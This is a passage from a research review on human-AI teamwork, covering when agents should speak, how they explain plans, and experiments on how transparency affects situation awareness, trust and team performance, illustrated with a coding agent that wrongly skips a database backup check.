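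An 80 percent threshold isn't very cautious. With two allocations, entropy drops below 80 percent of its maximum once the probability of one passes about 76 percent, so the agent may go ahead in silence with almost a one-in-four chance of being wrong. With four allocations, if the agent has ruled out two but can't choose between the others, its entropy is exactly half the maximum. It would then say nothing under the threshold of 0.7 that Groholski and colleagues used in their experiments, even though it has a 50 percent chance of being wrong. The rule also takes no account of how serious a mistake would be, so the agent needs to be just as sure before deleting a column as before chopping a lettuce.

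In the database case, the rule would have helped with the script but not with the backup. The engineer's message did not make clear who would run the script, so an agent that considered each possibility equally likely would have spoken up.

### What talking added in simulation

Groholski and colleagues tested their agents in kitchens where new orders arrived while the agents worked. In some runs, each agent could see the whole kitchen. In others, each agent saw only its own side and a shared counter, and had to work out the rest. For example, if a chopped tomato appeared on the counter, the agent could infer that its partner had a knife and a supply of tomatoes.

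When the whole kitchen was visible, agents that talked did about as well as silent ones, because each could already see what the other was doing. When part of it was hidden, talking produced an average speed-up of 0.585, calculated as the silent agents' time divided by the talking agents' time, minus 1. At that average, the silent agents would take almost 1.6 times as long. The advantage generally grew with the number of orders. It was largest with three orders in a kitchen where the two agents had different equipment, which makes sense because each depended more on work it couldn't see.

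These results come from six runs per configuration, each with a different random sequence of orders, in two kitchen layouts. The direction of the effect is believable, but its exact size could easily change with more runs. Sending messages also carried no penalty for the agents, and every message arrived.

The researchers acknowledge a limit that matters more for the division of tasks. Their agents' messages convey who intends to do what, but don't cover questions, negotiation or repair, meaning the work of fixing a misunderstanding. The partner can report that it is making the burger, but it can't object that it would rather not, or offer to swap. In terms of the five steps of a negotiation, these agents raise the assignment and register the result, with no real answer in between. (MICoBot, a robot that experimenters have tried with people, has its own formula for proposing who does each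 step.)

### Agreement without negotiation

Some agents hardly need to talk. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) placed two to six simulated robots on a grid with an equal number of goals. Each robot used a language model to rank the goals, and the robots exchanged rankings once. When two or more robots chose the same goal, each separately used its own copy of the model to decide which robot should have it. If their answers differed, they tried once more, and a random draw settled any remaining disagreement.

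Across 8,511 conflicts and seven models, the robots agreed in the first round more than 90 percent of the time with five of the models. The agreement rate was highest with Gemma 4 12B, at 99 percent, and lowest with two Llama models, at 71 and 61 percent. Most conflicts involved two robots, which would agree half the time if they named a winner at random, so 61 percent is a weak result.

Robots can agree perfectly without any reasoning by following a rule that the lowest-numbered robot always wins. More interestingly, the models tended to agree on sensible winners, and with every model, teams finished sooner on average than they did under that rule.

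This fits the finding that talking adds little when everyone can see everything. But the robots had other advantages that a person and an agent lack. They ran identical copies of one model, had the same description of the situation and the same table of distances, and all gained or lost together. Each model was even told in its prompt that the other robots were using the same model. An engineer may know about a deadline that her coding agent hasn't been told about, or dislike restoring backups, and neither would show up in a shared table of distances.

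### Speaking when it would change the partner's plan

The entropy rule looks only at the agent's own uncertainty, and Groholski and colleagues concede that it may not reflect what the partner already knows. An agent that is quite sure where the plates are will keep quiet while its partner searches every cupboard. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, had their agent ask a different question, namely whether a fact would change what its partner does next:

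value of sharing a fact = difference between the partner's plan with the fact and without it − cost of speaking

The difference here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Saying nothing has a value of zero, so the agent speaks only when the fact would change its partner's plan by more than the penalty for mentioning it. The agent values a question the same way, by how much the answer would change its own plan. In a household simulator, for example, the agent sees its partner open the fridge to look for plates and tells the partner that the plates are on the coffee table.

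This seems a better rule for working with a busy person, but it depends on the agent's estimate of what the partner believes. In the database case, the agent thought the engineer had told it about the backup, so it would have expected that telling her would not change her plan, and it would again have stayed silent.

A third option is to let the agents learn when to communicate. In *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to choose tasks and to decide when to query a human operator and which one to query. A query uses capacity the robot could have used to report its status, and a reply competes with the operator's commands, so the robots learn to ask when an answer is worth displacing those messages. The operators were also simulated, so the robots did not learn how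 interruptions affect real people.

### Explaining a plan by changing the person's model

Once an agent has decided to speak, it has to decide how much to say. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from the idea that a plan looks wrong to a person when her model of the task differs from the agent's. On their account, an explanation changes the person's model so that the agent's plan is optimal in it, and the best explanation is usually the smallest such change.

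Their example is the Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. It has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive across the room and put the block down, so tucking the arm looks like a waste of time. The person's model differs from the robot's in several places, but the robot only needs to mention that moving requires a tucked arm for the plan to make sense.

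To find the smallest explanation, a program starts from the person's model and adds the agent's facts, first one at a time and then in combinations, until the plan is the best one under the changed model. In tests on standard planning problems with ten differences between the models, one to three facts were enough. But the search can become slow as the number of differences grows. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

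A minimal explanation can also stop working when the person learns more about the robot. Suppose she later discovers that the Fetch must crouch before it moves. She doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so she expects a separate crouching step, and the plan looks wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, the smallest one that will still hold whatever else she learns about the robot's model. For the Fetch, it contains two facts, that tucking the arm lowers the torso and that moving requires a crouch. The extra fact seems well worth hearing for someone who will work with a robot for months.

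The method assumes that the agent has the person's model, in the same format as its own, and that she can work out the best plan as well as it can. Neither is realistic, as the researchers partly acknowledge. In a follow-up study with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested how people give such explanations by having volunteers explain a route to a teammate whose map was out of date. Those who weren't told to be brief mostly passed on every difference between the maps. A second group, told to use as little information as possible, mostly gave the minimal explanation. So people can produce minimal explanations but don't seem to do so by default, at least when the maps are small and nobody is in a hurry.

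People who receive an explanation may not make the smallest change to their beliefs either. Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, ran two studies and found that people tend to revise more of their beliefs than consistency requires. If the engineer learns that Sunday's backup failed, she could add an exception for Sunday, or she might stop believing that the backups are reliable at all. In the second case, an agent that had recorded only the exception would have the wrong model of her.

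More fundamentally, reconciliation works on the differences between two models, and in the database case both models contained the same mistake. A plan without a backup check already looked right to the engineer, so reconciliation would have required no change to the engineer's model, and the agent would have had nothing to explain.

Corrections can also go from the user to the robot. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai et al., 2026) describes a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that doesn't need a stored model of its user. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model finds the mismatch between the question and the robot's records. If the robot answers that the microwave is closed, the user can reply that it's open, and the system overwrites the record. In tests on recorded scenes, the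 system correctly explained a missing object every time and an unmet condition 79 percent of the time. The second figure rose to 92 percent after the researchers added a dictionary of odd names, such as the product name the robot used for a kitchen cabinet. They haven't yet run a study with users. The process also depends on the user being puzzled enough to ask a question, which the engineer wasn't.

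### Detecting that two people's models have diverged

An observer can sometimes notice a mismatch that neither party suspects. *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo, Shah and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to heart surgery. Near the end of an operation, a trainee anaesthetist gives the patient protamine, a drug that restores normal clotting. Protamine has to go in over five to ten minutes, but heparin, the drug it reverses, always goes in all at once, so a trainee may assume that protamine does too. A drape separates the trainee from the surgeon, so the surgeon can't see that the trainee is about to make this mistake.

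The program watches what each team member does and calculates how probable those actions would be under each understanding of the task. It picks the most probable understanding for each person separately and raises an alarm if those understandings differ. Bayesian Delegation uses the same reasoning, but to find one allocation that fits everybody rather than to compare two people's beliefs.

Seo and colleagues simulated 300 operations, in 155 of which the trainee had the wrong idea. When the surgeon asked for the drug, before any harm was possible, the program detected 119 of the 155 cases, or 76.8 percent. Its overall accuracy was 66.3 percent, which implies about 65 false alarms in the 145 operations where the team agreed. The researchers argue that false alarms matter less when lives are at stake. That is reasonable for one operation, but a surgical team that hears a false alarm in nearly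 half of its trouble-free operations may well start to ignore the program's warnings.

The simulation also made detection easier than it would be in a hospital. The researchers programmed the simulated trainees so that those who talked more were less likely to misunderstand the task, which let the program treat quietness as a warning sign. A real trainee might be quiet out of shyness. The program also had an accurate description of how each person behaves under each belief and a complete record of their actions.

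### What a simulated partner leaves out

Ying and colleagues ran their household task both with a simulated partner and with 12 people, so their results show what a simulation can miss. One comparison agent talked a lot, mostly about objects its partner didn't need. With the simulated partner, it did slightly better than an agent that never spoke, because it occasionally mentioned something useful. With people, it did no better than the silent agent, because they had stopped paying attention to it. The simulated partner took in every message, however many came before it, so the simulation couldn't have revealed this problem. GOMA, which spoke more selectively, did best in both tests.

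This kind of simulation can show that a method works if the partner behaves as the equations assume, but not whether a person would read the message, believe it, or do a task after accepting it. The simulated cooks never refuse a task because they are tired, and nobody holds them responsible for delays. The simulation includes trust only if a programmer writes a rule for it, and the results then depend on that rule.

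Wang and colleagues showed 45 volunteers six scenes of two software cooks at work and asked which task each cook was doing. Of the five methods tested, Bayesian Delegation came closest to the volunteers' guesses. Its inferences therefore resemble an onlooker's, which is encouraging, but the volunteers only watched, so the study did not test how well the method works with a human partner.

*Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) later tested the idea behind the surgical program with participants who did the work themselves. Sixty people each teamed up with a robot in two online games, one about moving heavy boxes and one about rescuing flood victims. The partners couldn't talk and often couldn't see each other. For half the participants, a software coach monitored both partners and paused the game when their intentions seemed to clash and it estimated that the benefit of interrupting would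 outweigh the disruption. It stepped in about four times per participant in the box game and twice in the flood game. Coached teams scored 90.8 at moving boxes, compared with 78.6 for uncoached teams, and rescued 6.1 of the seven flood victims, compared with 5.3.

This is good evidence that a well-timed interruption can help a person and a robot work together, but weaker evidence that it helps by aligning their mental models. The coach could see the whole map when the players could not, and each alert came with a recommended move, so people may have done better because they followed good advice. Separating these explanations would require a third group that got the alert without the recommendation.

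## Experiments on agents that explain themselves during shared work

Experiments can isolate the effect of explanations by keeping an agent's behavior the same and changing only what it tells its partner. The software coach was a less clean test because it also recommended moves. People who get explanations usually learn more about the agent and often rate it more highly, but it is much less clear that they do the task better.

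### What people learn from an explanation

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test in the video game Minecraft, where a person and an agent had to build a house from 89 blocks and fittings. The agent gathered wood and stone, made tools and put whatever it could spare in a shared chest. Only the person could build. The researchers wrote the agent's rules by hand as small decision trees, which are branching sets of questions that end in actions. The agent could display text but couldn't hold a conversation, so the results may not apply to agents that can.

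In the first of two studies, 48 people watched three ten-minute games. One game had no explanation, and another had short status messages such as "Chop Birch Wood". The third displayed the agent's current decision trees and highlighted the branch it was following. Every two minutes, the researchers paused the game and asked multiple-choice questions to measure situation awareness.

Explanations did not significantly affect level 1, perceiving what was happening, probably because the viewers could already see both players' screens. Both kinds of explanation improved level 2, understanding, but the trees helped more. Only the trees improved level 3, predicting what would come next. This makes sense because a status message covers what the agent is doing now, while a tree also shows what the agent would do if circumstances changed.

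Designers often plan such displays with the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. It sorts what an agent can display into three levels, each meant to support one level of the person's awareness.

- **Level 1** is the agent's current state, goals and plans. The coding agent would display that it will run the script at eleven.
- **Level 2** is its reasoning and the constraints it is working under. It would display that it counts the backup as checked because the engineer said backups run nightly.
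- **Level 3** is what it expects to happen, including the chance of failure and how uncertain it is. It would display that undoing a failed change should take twenty minutes, and that it hasn't tested this.

A person generally has to understand a situation before she can predict what comes next. The levels of the transparency model are independent, however, so a designer can display a prediction without the reasoning behind it. Doing so would be a mistake in the database case, where the engineer most needed to see why the agent skipped the check.

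*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several tests of the model. In one, by Selkowitz and colleagues, people watched for threats while monitoring a simulated robot that carried a squad's supplies. They understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its actions better when its display covered all three levels than when it covered only the first two. Adding the robot's uncertainty to the display brought no further improvement.

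How much people learn also depends on how much they need their partner. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022) describes an experiment in which 72 people searched a simulated disaster site with a robot called RescueBot. Each person worked with one of four versions. The silent version spoke only to ask for help it needed. The transparent version reported what it was doing, and the explainable version also gave its reasons. The adaptive version gave most reasons only once and cut back to essential messages in the last five minutes.

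Everyone did the task twice. In the low-interdependence version, the person and the robot each had four victims to rescue and their own drop-off zone. In the high-interdependence version, they had to bring eight victims to one zone in a fixed order. The robot also couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls, so it had to ask the person for help with both. The table gives the average share of situation awareness questions that people answered correctly.

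| RescueBot's style | Low interdependence | High interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
| Explainable | 47% | 71% |

When the person and the robot worked separately, any regular communication more than doubled the score, and giving reasons added little. When they depended on each other, people knew a good deal even about the silent robot, and only the explainable robot raised the score significantly above that level. Some of the questions differed between the two versions, so comparisons between them are rough.

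Explanations do seem to teach people something, but some of these tests are easy to pass. If a robot has just announced that it is heading for a particular area, its partner can easily say where it is, but may still not know what it would do in a situation it has never mentioned. Paleja and colleagues came closer to testing this by asking viewers how the agent would act under different conditions, although the decision trees had already shown them the rules needed to answer.

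### Whether the team does better

For their second study, Paleja and colleagues recruited 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience. Each built the house alone and then three times with the agent, once with each kind of display. The researchers told the participants that they were working with three different agents, though all three ran the same program.

People's solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers classed 17 people as "experts" and 13 as "novices". The novices finished sooner with status messages than with no explanation, but the decision trees didn't speed them up. The experts took longer with explanations than without them. Some displays also included the agent's guess about what the person was doing, and experts with this extra panel were slower than experts without it.

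The idea that beginners need explanations and experts don't is better treated as a hypothesis, because the two groups were small and the researchers formed them after seeing the data. They also never measured what the builders knew. They reasonably put their awareness questions to a separate set of people to avoid interrupting the building, so nobody can tell whether the experts who slowed down had gained a better mental model of the agent or had only lost time reading.

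*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations from an agent that had learned its behavior through practice. The agent played Overcooked, a cooking game, with 38 people, repeatedly choosing among 12 small tasks such as picking up an onion or serving a soup. It gave no explanations to 14 people, displayed short messages to another 14, and spoke the same messages aloud to the remaining 10. Each person played four 80-second games.

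People with the silent agent scored 125 on average, compared with 114 for people who received explanations. The gap is about half a standard deviation, but in a sample this small it could easily be due to chance (p = .14). The experiment was likely to detect an effect only if it was about 0.86 standard deviations or larger.

Fernandes and Sardinha find some hope in the rate of improvement, which was 9.3 points a game with explanations and 4.6 without, though this difference wasn't significant either (p = .09). That hope seems premature. If the scores are averages over the four games, and assuming steady improvement, people with explanations would have gone from about 100 points in the first game to 128 in the last, and people with the silent agent from about 118 to 132. On those figures, people with explanations improved faster because they started further behind, and they still scored slightly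 lower in the last game.

A much larger experiment found even less. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) analysed data from 279 people. Each person walked to a numbered work station while an agent worked out which station they were heading for and brought the right tool. Some people could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, some could click a button to see them, and the rest couldn't see them at all. A display like this might have revealed the agent's mistaken belief in the database case.

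In the experiment, though, the display made no significant difference to the number of steps the pairs needed (p = .97) or the time they took (p = .93). The agent may have been too easy to read for the display to help. When a person stepped away from a station, the agent multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. It committed to a station once the probability passed 0.95. If two stations were equally likely, one step away from either raised the other to 0.5 ÷ 0.525, or about 0.952, which was just enough for the agent to commit. People could therefore steer the agent by walking in a clear direction, and about two thirds of them worked out that it was following their movements, whereas the engineer had no such clue to what her agent believed.

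Transparency has a better record when the agent makes a proposal and the person decides whether to accept it. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each person completed three blocks of eight missions. In one block the agent showed only basic information about its plans, in another it added its reasoning, and in the third it also added its predictions and their uncertainty.

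The agent's recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted, so an operator who always accepted it would have been right in five. The more the agent displayed, the better people were at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, which is close to what calibrated trust means. They didn't take longer to decide, and their workload didn't rise. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different display, the fullest version again led to the best decisions, but people took longer to make them.

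Adding more detail can also undo the benefit. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, also covered in the 2018 review, an agent called RoboLeader suggested changes to a convoy's route. People made better choices when it gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, than when it gave none. When it also stated how old the information was, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour", people again accepted its suggestions too readily and did about as badly as with no reason. It isn't obvious how an hour-old report of fog should affect the choice of route. People given this extra detail also reported more trust in RoboLeader than people given only the reason.

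These results probably differ from the game results largely because of what people could do with the information. Mercado's operators had to make a decision, and the explanation bore directly on it. The Minecraft agent kept working whatever its partner thought of its reasons, and she couldn't give it instructions, so she could only adjust her own work. An engineer who has to approve a script is much like Mercado's operators, but if she is writing her own code while the agent writes something else, she is closer to the Minecraft builders.

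### Explanations that affect who does a task

Most of these experiments recorded how well the team did but not how it divided the work. The experiment by Verhagen and colleagues is an exception, because it measured reliance by counting the victims whom the person found first but left for the robot to rescue. People left more victims to the explainable and adaptive robots than to the silent one, and more to the adaptive robot than to the transparent one.

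The researchers suspect that one message was responsible. When the transparent robot set off, it named only the area it was moving to, while the explainable and adaptive robots also said which victim they were going to pick up. The adaptive robot dropped most of its reasons after giving them once but kept this one throughout, which fits this explanation. The message explains the robot's movement, but it also lets the person know that the robot has taken a task, so she can do something else. This suggests a small improvement for a coding agent. "Opening the backup page to verify last night's backup" is only a few words longer than "opening the backup page", and it would let the engineer know that the agent is doing the check.

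Verhagen and colleagues reported that people divided the rescues differently depending on communication style, but teams didn't measurably rescue victims faster or more accurately.

An announcement like this also creates an expectation, and the Overcooked agent was bad at meeting it. People who heard it speak rated their bond with it at 3.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for people who read its messages and 4.7 for people whose agent said nothing. One person with a silent agent wrote, "I think we became friends." Bond was the only one of 13 rating scales on which the groups still differed significantly after correcting for multiple comparisons.

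Fernandes and Sardinha blame how the agent made decisions. It chose its task again at every moment, so "I'll get the soup" described its current choice but didn't commit it to getting the soup. One person who read the messages noticed that it kept announcing one thing and doing another. The agent also had to wait at least six seconds between messages, which kept it from sending too many but could also keep it from reporting that it had switched tasks. Under the theory of joint commitment, a partner who drops a task has to make sure the others know, which this agent often couldn't do.

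That account is plausible, but the sound of the voice could also explain the result. The speech came from whatever synthetic voice each person's web browser supplied, and a grating voice might lower anyone's opinion of a teammate. Only ten people heard the speech. Text may have lacked this effect because several people didn't notice it until the later games.

The players' comments are in some ways more useful than the scores. One player said that real coordination was impossible because the agent could only guess what the player wanted and couldn't be told to act differently. This player's idea of ideal cooperation was to divide the tasks. Another wanted the agent to say "Get out the way" instead of announcing that it was trying to serve a plate. But players may be wrong about what would help them. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat et al., 2022) found that explanations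 describing a situation helped people more than explanations telling them what to do.

An agent that negotiates must sometimes refuse, which can reduce trust. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot that was needed for half of the fires. Halfway through, the robot declined to help because it was helping someone evacuate, whom the player didn't know about. It told half of the players only "I'm busy" and told the others that it couldn't come right now because it first had to help someone evacuate. In both cases it came back 30 seconds later. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

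| Average trust rating | "I'm busy" | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the refusal | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| At the refusal | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| End of the game | 6.2 | 7.9 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but by the end of the game trust had almost fully recovered among players who had heard the reason. Players who hadn't heard it regained only about half of the trust they had lost. Perhaps people react to being turned down before they think about why, and the reason helps only once they do.

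Players filled in a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game, and its results are less clear. Scores fell by 6.4 points among players who got no reason and by 5.8 among players who got one. Only the first drop was statistically significant, which Webb and colleagues count in favor of explaining. But the two drops are almost the same size, so the questionnaire is poor evidence that the explanation helped. "I'm busy" is also rather rude, and a polite refusal without a reason might have worked nearly as well.

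The players had no way to check the robot's explanation either. A false one might have restored their trust just as effectively, so the experiment doesn't show that they had calibrated their trust. When the robot refused a task and gave its reasons, the players also couldn't make a counteroffer, such as fetching the evacuee themselves.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* proposes extending Chen's model so that the person and the agent tell each other their goals, reasoning and predictions, and both keep track of which tasks belong to whom and which they share. The person keeps a privileged position in the agent's decisions and can, for example, tell it to ignore a constraint that no longer matters. The experiments in that review tested information going from the agent to the person. The two-way extension, which matters more for dividing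 tasks, was still a proposal.

### What the combined evidence shows

Most reviewers who have looked across many experiments report benefits from transparency. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) are among those who associate it with more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or a heavier perceived workload. But in research at the University of Toronto the same year, Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in one meta-analysis and couldn't conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

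These two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Using automation accurately means accepting its good advice and rejecting its bad advice, as Mercado's operators did. Task performance is broader and can include how quickly someone builds a house, which depends on many things besides how well they use the agent. An average over ten dissimilar experiments may also be too uncertain to settle the matter.

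Studies of more realistic work have had encouraging results. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) reviewed research on safety-critical work in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. In an experiment reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, the same three researchers and a colleague asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance in this setting but not mental workload.

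### Why ratings improve more reliably than performance

Ratings don't always improve when an agent shares its beliefs. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, people who could see the agent's beliefs were not significantly more satisfied than people who couldn't (p = .11). Its subtitle's claim that sharing beliefs "boosts collaboration perception" is based on written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and a researcher checked. Of the people without the display, 36 percent expressed confusion about the agent, while 49 percent of those who always had it described deliberately trying to influence the agent. This suggests that the display changed how people thought about the task, but it is weak evidence that they found the collaboration better.

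Still, explanations often improved people's opinions of an agent without improving performance. Participants in the Minecraft study, including the experts whom explanations slowed down, tended to rate the agent with decision trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent with no explanation. Verhagen's participants trusted all three communicative robots more than the silent one, with no matching gain in performance. Amitai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents that shared their intentions gained trust without improving results. The gain in trust seems to have a limit, however. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that trust stopped rising when they added uncertainty to the display, which is fine if the aim is to calibrate trust.

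One possible reason is that explanations take attention away from the job. A builder can't place blocks while she is reading a decision tree, so the lost time may offset the benefit of understanding more. This would explain why novices benefited from a short phrase but not from a tree, and why experts slowed down further when they had an extra panel to read.

If attention is the problem, explanations should help less when people are in a hurry. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an agent's advice about which vehicle to send on a mission. Greater transparency made them more accurate, but not enough to offset the harm from having less time. So reading explanations is a real burden, but it didn't cancel out their benefit.

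The results from workload questionnaires fit this idea less well. Verhagen, Mercado, Amitai, and Fernandes and Sardinha all used one, and none found that explanations raised people's workload. But people fill in these questionnaires after the task, and a two-second distraction at a bad moment might mean one fewer dish in Overcooked without making the whole game feel harder. Measuring where people look would be a better test than asking them how hard they worked.

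Another possibility is that skilled people have nothing to gain from an agent's explanations. Someone who knows the game well can often guess what a sensible partner will do, especially one tuned to be helpful, as Paleja's team did with theirs. The Overcooked players also rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. But no experiment described here recruited experts and novices in advance and compared them, so the idea remains mostly untested. The ship navigators are a reason to doubt its strongest form, since they knew their job well and transparency still affected their performance. Knowing a job well doesn't necessarily help someone predict an agent, and the engineer's expertise in databases didn't help her guess what the agent had written in its plan.

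The measures themselves probably explain much of why explanations affect ratings of the agent more than task performance. A rating scale directly measures what people think of the agent, which is what an explanation is most likely to change. A performance score also depends on reflexes, luck and the layout of the kitchen, and an explanation can affect it only indirectly, by first improving awareness. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance, so an explanation's effect on performance through awareness will be weaker than its effect on awareness itself.

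In Verhagen's study, when interdependence was high, people with the explainable robot scored about 15 percentage points higher on the awareness questions than people with the silent one. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.27 more points of team performance. If that relation is causal, the explanations would have raised team performance by about 4 points out of 100 (15 × 0.27). With 18 people in each group, a difference that small is very easy to miss.

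A rough calculation shows how large an experiment would have to be. Suppose an explanation raises awareness by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of awareness raises performance by 0.3 of one. The effect on performance is then

0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 standard deviations

An experimenter needs about 16 ÷ d² people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size d between them. For d = 0.15, that is around 700 per group, or 1,400 altogether. Those inputs are invented but not pessimistic. Even Amitai's experiment had only 279 people in three groups. Testing each person under every condition, as Mercado did, considerably reduces the number needed.

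Small samples can't fully explain these results, because performance was worse with explanations in several cases. The experts in Paleja's study became slower, and the Overcooked players who received explanations scored lower, though that difference may be due to chance. Ratings can also be misleading. RoboLeader's users trusted it more while choosing worse routes.

Performance scores can also fail to show that people are checking less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), greater transparency didn't make decisions more accurate, but people checked the automation less and no longer took longer over risky decisions. The researchers count this as a benefit, since people saved effort without becoming less accurate, and it is one if the automation is reliable enough to justify that confidence. But the engineer also saved effort by not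 checking, and this would have done no harm in any week when the backups were working.

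## Experiments on building shared mental models in mixed teams

Researchers who study explanations change what an agent tells its partner. Others have tried to build the shared mental model itself, for example by giving agents a common store of knowledge or by teaching people how an agent works before the task starts. They don't all target the same model. In the database case, a researcher could try to improve the engineer's model of the agent, the agent's record of what the engineer knows, or the match between the two. Most experiments have dealt with people's models of the agent.

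### Robots that share knowledge with each other

One of the largest gains in performance came from an experiment whose shared model left out what the person knew. In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, Gervits, Thurston and colleagues (2020) programmed robots with Scheutz and colleagues' rule-based framework. Each participant played an astronaut in a virtual spacecraft. The main job was to mark rocks and radiation zones on a map as a rover on Mars reported them. Fuel tubes also kept breaking in the spacecraft's three wings, and the participant had to shut off each damaged tube before one of two robots could repair it. The robots worked on their own unless the participant gave them a spoken order, which they obeyed whenever they could.

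All the robots ran the same program. When a robot finished in one wing, it moved to another that, according to its knowledge base, had no robot in it. For half the participants, the two robots shared one knowledge base, which always recorded where each robot was and what it had repaired. For the rest, each robot had its own knowledge base, which received information about the other robot only if the participant passed it on.

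| Average result | Shared knowledge | Separate knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the map | 81% | 63% |
| Damaged tubes repaired | 54% | 35% |
| Length of the mission (longer is better) | 689 seconds | 516 seconds |

The overall score, which multiplied accuracy by the length of the mission, was 9.51 with shared knowledge and 5.60 without. Robots with separate knowledge often ended up in the same wing, or one robot went to a wing the other had just dealt with, and each move took about 30 seconds. Participants could have prevented this by telling each robot what the other was doing, but they were busy with the map and generally neglected to.

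The size of the gap is uncertain. Gervits and colleagues recruited 36 people but analysed only 26. They excluded eight for failing to follow instructions, judged by a very short mission or a score of zero on the map. Those are also signs of poor performance, so excluding them could have changed the result in either direction.

Gervits and colleagues present the experiment as the first empirical support for the idea that shared mental models help people and agents work together. The experiment is good evidence that robots should share what they know with each other. But the robots stored nothing about the person's knowledge or goals, and participants rated their own situation awareness no higher when the robots shared knowledge. Similarly, a company could give two coding agents the same memory, and the engineer working with them might still not know what either had checked.

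### Teams with one or two AI members

*Let's Think Together!* (Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues, 2022) compared teams of three people with three-member teams that included one or two AI members. The teams worked in NeoCITIES, an emergency response simulation in which members must coordinate scarce resources under time pressure.

*Let's Think Together!* reports that the mixed teams developed a shared understanding over time much as the human teams did, and that communication sped this up. Messages about actions and explicitly shared goals were especially useful to mixed teams. This fits the RescueBot experiment, in which people left more victims to a robot that named the victim it was going to collect. People can often guess a human colleague's goal from her actions, but they may find a program's goal harder to guess. Schelble and colleagues varied who was on the team but not what the members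 said, so their evidence on messages is weaker than a direct test would give.

People in mixed teams trusted their AI teammates less and felt that the team had less shared understanding. The measured similarity of the members' mental models was inconsistent.

*I See You*, another NeoCITIES experiment, suggests that a team's score may not show how well its members share a mental model. Mixed teams outperformed human teams, and teams with more than one agent did best. But similarity between members' models followed a different pattern, tending to be higher with high spatial awareness in mixed teams and lower in human teams, though follow-up comparisons were inconclusive. An agent may raise the score simply by being quick at the simulation, whether or not its teammates understand it.

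### Ratings and agreement as measures

Hanna and Richards (2018), in *The impact of multimodal communication on a shared mental model*, studied people working with a virtual agent that communicated through words and nonverbal signals. They wanted to test whether communication improves the shared model, the shared model raises trust in the agent's decisions, trust makes people more committed to keeping their promises to the agent, and commitment improves performance. The agent tried to infer the person's intentions, so it had a limited model of its partner.

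As expected, better shared models correlated with more trust, trust with commitment, and commitment with performance. But as Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022) point out in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, people rated the quality of the shared model themselves. Someone who enjoyed working with the agent might give high marks on every scale. Trust could also raise the ratings of the shared model, since a person who already trusts an agent may assume that the two of them understand each other. Earlier research on human teams found that ordinary rating scales of shared models had almost no correlation with how people worked together.

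A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology has tried to find more objective measures. In one of its studies, Srivastava and colleagues had 90 people decide whether to go ahead with landing a probe on Mars. Each person made a decision, saw the AI's decision and could then change their own. One group saw no data on the conditions for landing, such as dust storms and satellite positions. A second group saw the data, and a third also had to answer questions about it. The researchers used agreement between the person's first decision and the AI's as a "crude measure" of shared situation awareness. People without the data tended to agree with the AI 60 to 85 percent of the time, and those with it 80 to 95 percent.

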